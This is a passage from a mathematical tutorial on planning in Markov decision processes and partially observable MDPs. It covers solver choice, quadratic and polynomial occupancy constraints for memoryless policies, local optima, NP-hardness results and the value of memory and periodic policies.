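Cost limits are harder to handle at γ = 1. Take the two-state model again, with the process starting in s1, a reward of 1 for staying and none for changing, and a limit of one half on the share of time spent in each state. An agent that changes state with probability one half at the first step and then stays put for ever meets both limits in expectation and earns an average reward of 1. No stationary policy can do both. One that changes state with a small probability p in both states earns 1 − p on average, and p can be arbitrarily small but not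 zero, since an agent that never moves spends all its time in s1. So with several recurrent classes, a stationary policy sometimes cannot reproduce the optimal η, although one always could in the discounted case.

### Choosing a solver

If there are no cost limits and the transition matrix fits in memory, Howard's method is the natural first choice. It needs only a routine for solving linear systems, and it returns a deterministic policy that its last iteration proves optimal. The simplex method makes sense after a small change to a solved problem, such as a new reward, because it can restart from the old policy.

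Problems with cost limits require a linear program solver, and the main choice is between simplex and interior-point methods. If several policies are optimal, an interior-point method ends in the middle of the set of optimal solutions, so it returns a policy that randomises unnecessarily. Most solvers offer a crossover step, which removes the unnecessary randomisation by moving from that point to a vertex.

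Recent tests on general linear programs give some idea of current solver speeds. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) introduces CPO3, an open-source solver that follows the same kind of central curve as the interior-point methods above, and compares it with established solvers on 435 programs from five collections. CPO3 solved 396 of them and the commercial solver CPLEX solved 376. Their average times, including a penalty for failures, were 8.6 and 11.0 seconds.

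The ranking of solvers depends on the collection and the settings. On the Mittelmann collection of 37 programs, CPLEX solved 20 and CPO3 13. On 49 programs from power-grid planning, CPLEX solved 21 in the benchmark configuration and all 49 with crossover and presolve (which simplifies a program before solving it) turned on. None of the five collections consists of MDPs, whose flow constraints have a much more regular structure, so the ranking may not carry over. Since presolve and crossover can matter this much, it makes sense to test two configurations of one solver on one's own model before buying another.

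## Turning partial observability into constraints

All the programs so far assume that the agent sees the state, but often it does not. A robot in a maze may sense only the walls around it, and a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease. An agent that acts on its current observation alone has to use the same action probabilities in two states that look the same to it. This requirement adds polynomial equations between entries of η that the flow constraints leave free, so planning is no longer a linear program.

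### Observations and memoryless policies

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set of observations and an observation kernel β, where β(o|s) is the probability of observing o in state s. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The reward and the next state still depend only on the true state and the action.

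We can write β as a matrix with one row per state and one column per observation, where each row sums to one. If β is the identity matrix, the state is fully observable.

A memoryless policy π(a|o) chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current observation. This restriction is milder than it sounds because, as *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) points out, a policy with finite memory is a memoryless policy in a larger model whose state includes the memory. The next section examines the drawbacks of this restriction.

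In state s, the agent sees o with probability β(o|s) and then plays a with probability π(a|o). Its overall probability of playing a in s is therefore

τ(a|s) = Σₒ β(o|s) π(a|o),

or τ = βπ in matrix form. This is the effective policy. Suppose s2 shows o1 or o2 with probability one half each, and the agent plays a1 whenever it sees o1 and a2 whenever it sees o2. In s2 it then plays each action half the time, although it never randomises.

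An effective policy is a policy over states, so its occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints and its reward is still ⟨r, η⟩. Partial observability only changes which state policies the agent can carry out.

### The effective policy polytope

Memoryless policies form a polytope, and the map from a policy π to its effective policy τ is linear, so the effective policies also form a polytope, which Müller and Montúfar call the effective policy polytope.

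With two states and two actions, a state policy is a point in the unit square whose coordinates are the probabilities of a1 in s1 and in s2. An agent that sees the state can reach the whole square. An agent that sees only observations can reach just the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) if both states always produce the same observation. If s1 always shows o1 and s2 shows o1 or o2 equally often, it can reach the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0, ½), (1, ½) and (1, 1). The policy that alternates between the two states is the corner (1, 0), which lies outside both the diagonal and the parallelogram.

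### Where linearity breaks

The effective policy polytope has a description by linear equations and inequalities in τ, and the flow constraints are linear in η. The problem is the step between them, because τ is a ratio:

τ(a|s) = η(s,a) / ρ(s).

If s1 and s2 look the same, the agent must play a with the same probability in both:

η(s1,a) / ρ(s1) = η(s2,a) / ρ(s2).

Multiplying both sides by ρ(s1) ρ(s2) gives

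η(s1,a) ρ(s2) = η(s2,a) ρ(s1).

Since ρ(s) is the sum of η(s,a) over actions, both sides are quadratic in η.

Some restrictions on the policy give linear constraints on η. For example, requiring the agent to play a1 in s1 at least 10% of the time gives η(s1,a1) ≥ 0.1 ρ(s1). Müller and Montúfar show that a linear condition on τ that involves k states becomes a polynomial condition of degree k on η, so only conditions that link several states give nonlinear constraints.

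An agent can produce any distribution over actions in a given state by using that distribution for every observation. Every non-trivial constraint from partial observability must therefore involve more than one state, so the program stays linear only if the observations reveal the state.

### Deterministic observations

In many models, including most mazes, each state always produces the same observation. The observations then sort the states into groups. Let S(o) be the group that shows o, and pick one state s₀ in each group as its reference state. The agent can carry out a state policy exactly when every other state in the group has the same action probabilities as s₀. In terms of η, this means

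η(s₀,a) ρ(s) − η(s,a) ρ(s₀) = 0

for every other state s in the group and every action a. Writing out ρ as a sum, the product η(s₀,a) η(s,a) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

Σ [ η(s₀,a) η(s,a′) − η(s₀,a′) η(s,a) ] = 0, summed over the actions a′ other than a.

One action per state is redundant. Summing the equations for s over all actions gives ρ(s₀)ρ(s) − ρ(s)ρ(s₀) = 0, which is always true, so the equation for the last action follows from the others. A group of |S(o)| states thus needs (|S(o)| − 1)(|A| − 1) equations. Adding these up over all observations gives

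(|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1) quadratic equations,

where |O| is the number of observations. The full program, as Müller and Montúfar state it, is to maximise ⟨r, η⟩ subject to the flow constraints, these quadratic equations and η ≥ 0.

For 20 states, 4 actions and 12 observations, this gives 80 unknowns, 20 linear equations and 24 quadratic ones. Subtracting the number of equations from the number of unknowns leaves 36, which is also the number of free parameters in a memoryless policy, three for each of the 12 observations. This subtraction is a quick check that no constraint is missing. Müller and Montúfar give the example of a maze with 13 cells and four moves, in which the agent senses only the directions it can move in, so there are seven possible observations. The maze problem has 52 unknowns, 13 flow constraints and 18 quadratic equations, which leaves 21 free parameters, or three for each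 observation.

The equations make the rows of η for states in the same group proportional. Since proportional rows with positive sums have entries with the same signs, only |O||A| of the |S||A| non-negativity constraints are needed.

Dressler, Garrote-López and colleagues (2022) study the same kind of problem in connection with state aggregation and describe it as a linear program with additional quadratic constraints.

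### The alternation example with indistinguishable states

Suppose that both states of the alternation example produce the same observation, so that the agent is effectively blind. The starting distribution is uniform and γ = 0.9, as before. With two states, two actions and one observation there is (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1 quadratic equation:

η(s1,a1) η(s2,a2) = η(s1,a2) η(s2,a1).

We can check it at the four vertices of the occupancy polytope.

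| Policy | η(s1,a1) η(s2,a2) | η(s1,a2) η(s2,a1) | Feasible when blind | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 0.25 | 0 | no | 1 |
| Always a1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.05 |
| Always a2 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0.05 |
| Never change state | 0 | 0.25 | no | 0 |

A blind agent has a single parameter, the probability p of playing a1. From step 1 onwards it is in s2 with probability p, because a1 always leads there. So

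ρ(s1) = 0.05 + 0.9(1−p) and ρ(s2) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

It earns a reward when it plays a1 in s1 or a2 in s2, which gives

R(p) = p ρ(s1) + (1−p) ρ(s2) = 0.05 + 1.8 p(1−p).

The best choice is p = 0.5, where all four entries of η are 0.25 and R is 0.5. An agent that sees the state earns 1. Raising γ does not help, because for general γ, R = (1−γ)/2 + 2γp(1−p), whose maximum is 0.5 at every γ.

The program gives the same answer without any mention of p. Use the two flow constraints to eliminate η(s1,a2) and η(s2,a1) from the quadratic equation. The terms simplify to

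R = 0.5 − 180 (η(s1,a1) − η(s2,a2))².

The feasible set is therefore an arc of a parabola. Its ends are the two constant policies, where the difference in brackets is 0.05 and −0.05, and its highest point is at R = 0.5. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, draw the same picture for a similar two-state model with long-run average reward. The probability distributions over the four state-action pairs form a tetrahedron, and those a blind agent could produce form a twisted surface inside it. The feasible set is the curve where this surface meets the flat region of distributions that satisfy the flow constraints.

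### The feasible set is not convex

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its points. The occupancy polytope is convex, but the blind agent's feasible set is not. Recall that the average of the occupancy measures of always-a1 and always-a2 has 0.025 on (s1,a1) and (s2,a2), and 0.475 on the other two pairs. Then

η(s1,a1) η(s2,a2) = 0.000625, but η(s1,a2) η(s2,a1) ≈ 0.2256,

so the average violates the constraint. The matching state policy plays a1 with probability 0.05 in s1 and 0.95 in s2, which a blind agent cannot do. The single coin toss at the start, which gives the same η, is no way out for a memoryless agent, because it would have to remember the result.

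A linear objective has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, which is the set of all mixtures of its points, so non-convexity would not be a problem if we could describe the hull. In this example we can, by changing the "=" in the parabola's equation to "≤" and adding the condition R ≥ 0.05. In general we are unlikely to find a description that is easy to optimise over, because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

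### Noisy observations

When a state can produce several observations, the condition on τ is that some memoryless policy π satisfies βπ = τ. If the columns of β are linearly independent, at most one matrix π does so, and we can calculate it. The usual tool is the pseudo-inverse

β⁺ = (βᵀβ)⁻¹βᵀ,

which gives π = β⁺τ. There are two things to check. The matrix τ must be of the form βπ at all, which gives equations, and the entries of β⁺τ must be non-negative, which gives inequalities. The rows of β⁺τ sum to one automatically.

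For the inequalities, let K(o) be the set of states with a non-zero entry in row o of β⁺. Substituting τ(a|s) = η(s,a)/ρ(s) and multiplying by ρ(s) for every state in K(o) gives one polynomial for each observation and action:

Σₛ β⁺(o,s) η(s,a) ∏ ρ(s′) ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the states s in K(o), and the product over the other states s′ in K(o). The polynomial's degree is the number of states in K(o). For an η that a memoryless policy can produce, the left side equals π(a|o) times the product of ρ(s) over all s in K(o), so it is zero exactly when the agent never plays a after seeing o. Müller and Montúfar point out that these polynomials depend only on β, so a planner can reuse them after changing the rewards, the transitions or the discount factor.

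Suppose the sensor in the alternation example always shows o1 in s1, and shows o1 or o2 with equal probability in s2. Müller and Montúfar use this sensor in a worked example with the same rewards, but with γ = 0.5 and with a1 leading to s1 and a2 to s2. The matrix and its inverse are

| | o1 | o2 |
|---|---|---|
| **β**, row s1 | 1 | 0 |
| **β**, row s2 | ½ | ½ |

| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| **β⁻¹**, row o1 | 1 | 0 |
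| **β⁻¹**, row o2 | −1 | 2 |

The row for o1 gives η(s1,a) ≥ 0, which the program already contains. The row for o2 means that π(a|o2) = 2τ(a|s2) − τ(a|s1), which gives

2 η(s2,a) ρ(s1) − η(s1,a) ρ(s2) ≥ 0 for both actions.

For a1, this expands to

η(s1,a1) η(s2,a1) + 2 η(s1,a2) η(s2,a1) − η(s1,a1) η(s2,a2) ≥ 0.

The degree does not depend on how many states can produce the observation. The constraint for o1 has degree 1 although both states can produce o1, while the constraint for o2 has degree 2 although only s2 can produce o2. To find what the agent does after seeing o2, we have to subtract the part that comes from o1 from its behaviour in s2.

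The best policy with this sensor plays a2 on o2, because only s2 produces o2. On o1 it plays a1 with probability p, so that

R = (0.05 + 1.825p − 0.9p²) / (1 + 0.45p).

The maximum, about 0.688 at p ≈ 0.84, lies between 0.5 for the blind agent and 1 for full observation. At this point the constraint for a1 holds with equality because the agent never plays a1 on o2.

This feasible set has four vertices and four edges, like the square of memoryless policies. Müller and Montúfar prove that the feasible set and the policy set match in this way whenever the columns of β are independent and the agent visits every state under every policy. The vertices still correspond to deterministic policies, but some edges and faces are now curved, so the maximum can lie between vertices and there can be local optima that are not global.

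### How large the polynomials get

If K(o) has k states, Müller and Montúfar count k|A|^(k−1) monomials, the products of entries of η, in each polynomial. Some of them coincide. In the example above the formula gives four, and merging two of them leaves three. In general, at most |A|^k − (|A|−1)^k remain after merging. With four actions the numbers are:

| States in K(o) | Monomials by the formula | At most, after merging |
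|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 781 |
| 10 | 2.6 million | 990,000 |
| 20 | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

A planner can avoid the expansion by adding the ρ(s) as variables and leaving the products as they are. Each polynomial then has only k terms, but each term is a product of k small numbers. With 20 states and an average occupancy of 0.05, the products are around 10⁻²⁶, far below typical solver tolerances.

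When there are more states than observations, it is better to choose |O| states whose rows of β are linearly independent and invert only that part of the matrix than to use the pseudo-inverse. Both methods give the same π for every effective policy, but with the smaller inverse the inequalities have degree at most |O|. The same choice gives the equations, because every other row of β is a linear combination of the chosen rows, and the rows of τ must satisfy the same relation.

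For example, suppose s1 always shows o1, s2 always shows o2, and s3 shows either with probability one half. The row of s3 is the average of the other two, so the agent's behaviour in s3 must be the average of its behaviour in s1 and s2:

2 η(s3,a) ρ(s1) ρ(s2) = η(s1,a) ρ(s2) ρ(s3) + η(s2,a) ρ(s1) ρ(s3).

The inequalities are η(s1,a) ≥ 0 and η(s2,a) ≥ 0, while the pseudo-inverse would have given cubic ones. The number of equations is again (|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1), but each can have degree up to |O| + 1. With deterministic observations, each row of β equals the row of its reference state, and the method gives the same quadratic equations as before.

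### When the columns of β are dependent

If the columns of β are linearly dependent, different memoryless policies can have the same effective policy, and the formula π = β⁺τ returns a single matrix π whose entries may not be probabilities. Any sensor with more observations than states has this problem. Suppose s1 produces o1 or o2 with equal probability, and s2 produces o2 or o3 with equal probability. An agent that plays a1 only on o1 has τ(a1|s1) = 0.5 and τ(a1|s2) = 0. The pseudo-inverse then gives a1 the values 2/3, 1/3 and −1/3 on the three observations. The constraint β⁺τ ≥ 0 would therefore rule out a policy that the agent can carry out.

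Some cases are easy to repair. If the columns for two observations are proportional, the observations carry the same information about the state, and we can merge them without changing the effective policies. The two-state model of Montúfar and colleagues has two observations that are equally likely in both states, so merging them gives the blind case.

Otherwise the planner has to eliminate π from the system τ = βπ step by step. Müller and Montúfar list several algorithms for this, among them Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining its lower and upper bounds. In the three-observation example, let x be the probability of a1 on o2. The probabilities on o1 and o3 are then 2τ(a1|s1) − x and 2τ(a1|s2) − x, and both must lie between 0 and 1. Some x satisfies all the bounds exactly when

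|τ(a1|s1) − τ(a1|s2)| ≤ ½.

This becomes two quadratic inequalities in η. The best reward in the alternation example with this sensor is 0.75. The elimination is short here, but in general the number of inequalities can grow very quickly.

When β is square, another option is to perturb it slightly to make it invertible. Müller and Montúfar cite a bound for this case. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the perturbation moves at most ε of the probability in each row, an optimal policy for the perturbed model is within 2εγ/(1−γ) of the best for the original model. At γ = 0.9999 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.02. However, the inverse used in the constraints can have very large entries. They are about 250,000 if we perturb the sensor of Montúfar and colleagues by 10⁻⁶ in this way.

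### When the agent does not visit every state

We multiplied by ρ(s) to turn the ratios into polynomials. This step is reversible only if ρ(s) is positive. If ρ(s) is zero, the polynomial constraint can hold while the original condition fails.

Suppose we add a third state s3 to the blind alternation example. It produces the same observation as the others, but the process never starts there and no action leads there. If we choose s3 as the reference state, the constraints compare s1 and s2 only with s3. Since ρ(s3) = 0, both sides of each constraint are zero, so the constraints no longer link s1 to s2. The solver then returns alternation with R = 1, although no memoryless policy earns more than 0.5.

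One can delete states that no policy reaches. States that only some policies reach are a greater problem, because a solver can raise the objective by avoiding such a state, which makes the constraints that contain it hold trivially. With deterministic observations, it is enough to write the equation for every pair of states in a group instead of using a reference state. This does not help with noisy observations, because a single unvisited state makes every term of a polynomial zero.

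Müller and Montúfar therefore assume that ρ(s) is positive in every state under every policy. This holds if every state has positive starting probability and γ < 1, or if every transition has positive probability. A planner can make it true by starting the process in a uniformly random state with a small probability ε. As before, in a fully observable model without cost limits, a policy that is best for the modified start is also best for the original one. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, stress that this is not true under partial observability. For example, if the blind alternation process always starts in s1, the best p is about 0.53 rather than 0.5. Still, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy that is best for the modified start falls at most ε/(1−ε) short of the best policy for the original start, whatever γ is.

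### Keeping the policy as a variable

We can avoid both assumptions by not eliminating π. Keep π(a|o) as additional unknowns and require

η(s,a) = ρ(s) Σₒ β(o|s) π(a|o) for every s and a,

together with the flow constraints and the condition that π(·|o) is a probability distribution for every o. Montúfar and colleagues describe the feasible set in this way for the long-run average reward, with one condition for what the policy can represent and one for the flow.

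Every constraint that links π to η is quadratic, however noisy the sensor. The columns of β need not be linearly independent, because the program never has to recover π. Unvisited states cause no problems either, because if ρ(s) = 0, the equations for s reduce to 0 = 0 and all the other states still share the same π. In the example with the third state, the program gives the correct optimum of 0.5.

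The constraints are linear in η when π is fixed, and linear in η and π together when the state occupancies are fixed. They are not jointly convex, so this form of the program only describes the same curved feasible set with more variables.

A variant replaces η with the values V(s). Müller and Montúfar attribute it to Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2006). It maximises (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s), where V has to satisfy

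V(s) = Σₐ τ(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ α(s′|s,a) V(s′) ], with τ = βπ.

The products are now between the policy and the values. In the dual program for a fully observable model, V only had to be at least as large as the right-hand side for each action. Here V must equal the average of the right-hand side over the agent's actions, because the agent cannot always choose the best action in each state separately.

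For a model with 20 states, 4 actions and 12 deterministic observations, the sizes are:

| Unknowns | Number of unknowns | Linear equations | Quadratic equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 80 | 20 | 24 |
| η and π | 128 | 32 | 60 |
| V and π | 68 | 12 | 20 |

Each version leaves 36 free parameters. With noisy observations, the last two rows stay the same, but the equations in the first row can reach degree 13 and the program needs additional inequalities.

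Anderson and Montúfar ask which vectors V are the values of some memoryless policy. A linear program can check any given V, because the equations above are linear in π once V is fixed. They also eliminate π to describe the set of such vectors using determinants that depend only on V. The set is a union of pieces, one for each choice of rows and columns of a matrix, which has 32 rows and 48 columns for a model of the size in the table. At full rank there are about 2.3 trillion ways to choose the columns, though many of the pieces may be empty. They present this as a description of the geometry and note that it does not directly lead to an efficient algorithm. The program in η is much shorter when observations are deterministic, because each quadratic equation involves only two states.

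## Local optima, randomised policies and the cost of having no memory

A linear objective over a polytope has no poor local optima. If a better point exists, the straight line towards it stays inside the polytope and R rises along it. Under partial observability, the curved set of occupancy measures that a memoryless agent can reach often contains no such line, so a search that makes only small improvements can stop at a poor policy.

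### A local optimum in the alternation example

Keep the dynamics of the alternation example, in which a1 always leads to s2 and a2 always leads to s1, but reward the agent for staying where it is. It now earns 1 for a1 in s2, 0.8 for a2 in s1, and nothing otherwise. The two states look the same, γ = 0.9 and the start is uniform. If the agent plays a1 with probability p, then

R(p) = p (0.05 + 0.9p) + 0.8 (1−p)(0.95 − 0.9p) = 0.76 − 1.43p + 1.62p².

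On this curve, R falls from 0.76 at p = 0 to 0.44 at p ≈ 0.44, then climbs to 0.95 at p = 1. Gradient ascent that starts below p ≈ 0.44 ends at p = 0, so a start drawn uniformly at random leads to the worse policy about 44% of the time.

Always playing a1 is also the best policy for an agent that sees the state. Here partial observability doesn't lower the optimum, but it makes the optimum harder to find. The advantages under the policy that always plays a2 show why. Its values are V(s1) = 8 and V(s2) = 7.2. Playing a1 once in s2 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48, a gain of 0.28, while playing it once in s1 is worth 6.48, a loss of 1.52. An agent that sees the state switches to a1 in s2 only. Staying in s2 is then worth 10, so it pays to switch in s1 too. A blind agent has to change both states at once, and the slope of R at p = 0 is

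0.05 × 0.28 − 0.95 × 1.52 = −1.43.

For a discount factor γ, the slope at p = 0 is 0.1 − 1.7γ. Lowering γ therefore removes the local optimum only when γ is below about 0.06, which is too low to be practical.

### The same trap in occupancy space

The flow constraints reduce the new objective to the linear function R = 0.9 + η(s1,a1) − 2.8 η(s2,a2). The blind agent's feasible set is still the parabola arc between the two constant policies. The objective was highest at the top of the arc under the original rewards, but it is highest at the ends under the new ones.

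Along the straight line between the ends, R rises steadily from 0.76 to 0.95. An agent that sees the state can follow this line, but a blind memoryless agent can produce only its two endpoints. Müller and Montúfar prove that in every MDP a continuous path of policies leads from any policy to an optimal one without R ever falling.

Changing variables therefore cannot remove a local optimum if every policy visits every state and the columns of β are linearly independent. Under these conditions, each memoryless policy has its own η, and small changes in one correspond to small changes in the other. A policy that no small change improves therefore has an η that no small feasible change improves. Müller and Montúfar show that the same holds for all critical points. A point is critical if the slope of R is zero in every direction within the face that contains it, so every vertex is critical.

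Changing the metric doesn't help in this example either, because the feasible set is a curve and the metric affects only how fast a gradient flow moves uphill along it. With more parameters, the metric can change which local optimum the flow reaches from a given start, but not the set of local optima.

### How complicated R can be

The state occupancy ρ solves a system of linear equations, one per state, so each of its entries is a ratio of two determinants. The policy in state s affects only the column for s, and a determinant is linear in each column. R is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in the policy. Müller and Montúfar show that if the agent changes its behaviour on only one observation, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation.

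The degree is 1 in the leaving example and 2 in the blind alternation example. It is also 2 in the noisy-sensor version of the alternation example when the agent varies its behaviour on o1, because both states can produce o1. A ratio of degree 1 never has an isolated peak in the middle of a line, so an agent never needs to randomise on an observation that identifies the state.

The degree also limits the number of critical points. For a blind agent with two actions, R is a rational function of p with degree at most |S|, so it has at most 2|S| − 2 interior critical points unless it is constant. Müller and Montúfar use the geometry of the feasible set to lower this bound to |S|, or |S| + 2 counting the two endpoints, for almost all rewards, transitions and starting distributions.

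A problem may have fewer critical points than the bound allows. Müller and Montúfar give a blind example with three states, for which the bound allows up to three interior critical points. There are two if the process starts in s1 or s3. If it starts in s2, both constant policies are strict local optima.

For noisy sensors they have a bound for each face of the policy set, assuming that β is invertible. It gives zero for the interior, so for almost all rewards the best policy never plays some action after some observation. For a face with one forbidden action after observation o, the bound is

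d (d−1)^(|S|(|A|−1)−1),

where d is the number of non-zero entries in the row of β⁻¹ for o. In the sensor example d is 1 for o1 and 2 for o2, so the bound is 0 for forbidding an action on o1 and 2 for forbidding one on o2. This leaves two of the four edges to search, apart from the corners. Their version of this example has a local optimum worth about 0.75, where 5 of their 15 policy gradient runs ended, while the best policy earns 0.83.

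The bound grows too fast to be a useful count in larger problems. It also counts complex solutions, so with ten states, two actions and d = 10, it allows about 3.9 billion critical points on one face.

### How much an optimal policy must randomise

A memoryless agent may need to randomise because a fixed response to an ambiguous observation can trap it in a loop. Kaelbling (1996) gives the example of an agent looking for a printer, where every deterministic rule from observations to actions takes infinitely many steps on average to reach it. In the original blind alternation example, the best policy is a fair coin flip. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes a blind three-state problem where the best policy at γ = 0.9 plays one of its two actions about 39% of the time.

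*Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) proves that if at most k states can produce an observation, some optimal memoryless policy uses at most k actions after it. For any policy and any observation that k states can produce, the value of the agent's next action in each of these states is linear in the action probabilities. Choosing new probabilities that maximise this value in one of the states without lowering it in the other k − 1 is a linear program with one equation and k − 1 inequalities. By the same counting argument as for cost limits, it has a solution that gives positive probability to at most k actions. Doing this for every observation gives a policy that is at least as good from every state.

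The result also holds for the long-run average reward if, under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Müller and Montúfar note that the bound is tight in some cases, and the blind alternation example is one.

In the maze with 13 cells and four moves, three observations each belong to a single cell, three are each shared by two cells, and one is shared by four. The agent can act deterministically on the first group and randomise between two moves on each observation in the second. Once the planner has chosen these moves, 6 free parameters remain instead of 21. There are 6³ × 4³ = 13,824 ways to choose the moves, so the bound replaces one search over 21 parameters with 13,824 searches over 6.

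Montúfar and Rauh point out that the k actions need not be those the agent would choose if it knew the state. A safe action that is second best in every state can be the best response to an ambiguous observation.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* says that stochastic memoryless policies can do significantly better than deterministic ones, but *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites experiments that cast doubt on how general this advantage is. The second paper considers only deterministic policies, which are more predictable, an advantage where safety matters.

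### The best policy depends on where the process starts

In the original blind alternation example, the best p changes only slightly with the starting distribution, but the effect can be much larger in other cases. A memoryless agent trades off the values of states that look alike, weighting each state by its occupancy, which depends on where the process starts.

Suppose we raise the reward for staying in s1 from 0.8 to 0.92. An agent that sees the state now stays wherever it starts. A blind agent that starts in s1 earns 0.92 by always playing a2 and 0.90 by always playing a1. If it starts in s2, it earns 0.828 by always playing a2 and 1 by always playing a1. Always playing a2 is therefore better only if the probability of starting in s1 is above about 0.896. As that probability rises past the threshold, the best p jumps from 1 to 0, so a small error in μ near the threshold can reverse the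 recommended policy.

For the same reason, the best policy at the start may not be the best one later. After some steps the state distribution has changed, and solving the problem again from there could give a different p. A policy that changes over time can therefore beat every fixed one.

### Finding the best memoryless policy is hard

Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Allowing randomised policies turns a choice between separate policies into a smooth problem, but Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best one is still NP-hard, even for a blind agent.

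Their proof uses independent sets. An independent set in a graph is a set of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and finding the largest one is NP-hard, even if every node has exactly three neighbours. For such a graph, they build an MDP with one state and one action per node. As in the alternation example, each action leads to its own state from everywhere. An action costs 1/γ if its node is the current state or a neighbour of it, and nothing otherwise. The occupancies are then ρ = (1−γ)μ + γπ, and with a uniform start the expected cost is a constant plus

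Σ π(i) π(j), summed over all ordered pairs of nodes that are equal or neighbours.

If an agent spreads its choices evenly over an independent set of size j, this sum is 1/j. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the minimum is 1 divided by the size of the largest independent set. Computing the best blind policy's cost therefore also gives that size. Up to constants, the original blind alternation example is this problem for a graph with two nodes and no edge. Its largest independent set has size two, so the best policy is to flip a fair coin.

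Their second result is that deciding exactly whether a blind policy can reach a given cost is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers exceeds a given integer. In the construction behind it, each state i costs cᵢ per step until the agent plays action i, which ends the process. The best probabilities depend on the square roots of the costs. With two such states, equally likely starts, costs of 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, the agent should play action 1 with probability (11√2 − 12)/9 ≈ 0.395, which is irrational. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes the square-root problem as open since 1976. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or even shown that it lies in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

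The table compares these results with the complexity of planning for other kinds of agent. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and is probably larger.

| What the agent may use | Deterministic policies | Randomised policies |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | Polynomial time | No gain |
| Nothing | Polynomial time, by trying each action | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
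| The current observation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| The observation and a memory of fixed size | NP-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| The full history, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | No gain |
| The full history, for ever | Undecidable | No gain |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Giving up memory makes planning easier in this sense, but it remains difficult.

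These are worst-case results, and some special cases are simple. Vlassis and colleagues describe one for a blind agent, in which each action is as likely to move the process from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and the reward depends only on the state and is proportional to that state's starting probability. R is then convex in the action probabilities, so repeating some single action is optimal, and the planner can find it by trying each one.

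### What one bit of memory buys

In the original alternation example, where changing state earns 1, a blind memoryless agent earns at most 0.5. Now let the agent remember its last action. After a1 it must be in s2 and after a2 in s1, so from step 1 onwards it knows the state and alternates. Only the first step is a guess, and

R = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

No blind agent can do better, because nothing can improve the first guess. The memoryless blind agent falls 0.5 short of one that sees the state, with 0.45 of that due to missing memory and 0.05 to missing observations. As γ approaches 1, the loss from the first guess vanishes, while the memoryless agent stays at 0.5.

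We plan for such an agent in a larger model where its policy is memoryless. The state is the pair (s, m), where m is the content of the memory, and the observation is (o, m). Sinha and Mahajan call (s, m) the product process. Apart from the observations, the larger model is an ordinary MDP, so the flow constraints, the occupancy measure and the polynomial constraints all carry over.

For the alternation example, the larger model has four states and two observations. The best policy plays a2 if m = a1 and a1 if m = a2, and m can start at either value. This policy is deterministic, so one bit of memory removes the need to randomise. If m starts as a1, the state (s2, m = a2) never occurs and the planner should delete it.

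In the version that rewards staying, the policy that always plays a2, worth 0.76, is still a local optimum even with the same bit of memory. With the memory again set to a1, raising the probability of a1 after m = a1 changes R at a rate of 0.05 × 0.28 − 0.05 × 1.52 = −0.062, and raising it after m = a2 lowers R faster.

### How memory enlarges the program

The table gives the size of the program in η for the model with 20 states, 4 actions and 12 deterministic observations. An agent that writes its own memory chooses both an action and a new memory value at each step, which also multiplies the number of actions.

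| Memory | States | Observations | Actions | Unknowns | Quadratic equations | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 4 | 80 | 24 | 36 |
| Last action | 80 | 48 | 4 | 320 | 96 | 144 |
| One bit the agent writes | 40 | 24 | 8 | 320 | 112 | 168 |
| Previous observation | 240 | 144 | 4 | 960 | 288 | 432 |
| Previous two observations | 2,880 | 1,728 | 4 | 11,520 | 3,456 | 5,184 |

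Each further observation in the window multiplies every count except the number of actions by 12. Many combinations may be impossible, as in a maze where the previous observation must come from a neighbouring cell, and deleting them can shrink the program a lot. A bit that the agent writes itself enlarges the program less, but the planner must work out what to store in it.

### Clocks and periodic policies

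An agent can also improve on a fixed memoryless policy by changing its rule over time. If the blind agent in the original alternation example plays a1 at even steps and a2 at odd steps, it earns 0.95, the same as if it remembered its last action. Such a periodic policy needs only a clock. To plan for it, we add the clock to the state, which multiplies the numbers of states and observations by the clock's period L.

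Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, measure the benefit on an endless row of positions. At each position, one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent a step to the right, while the other costs 1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees one of two observations, which do not identify its position. They searched all deterministic periodic policies up to period 10 at γ = 0.9. In terms of R, the best results are:

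| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
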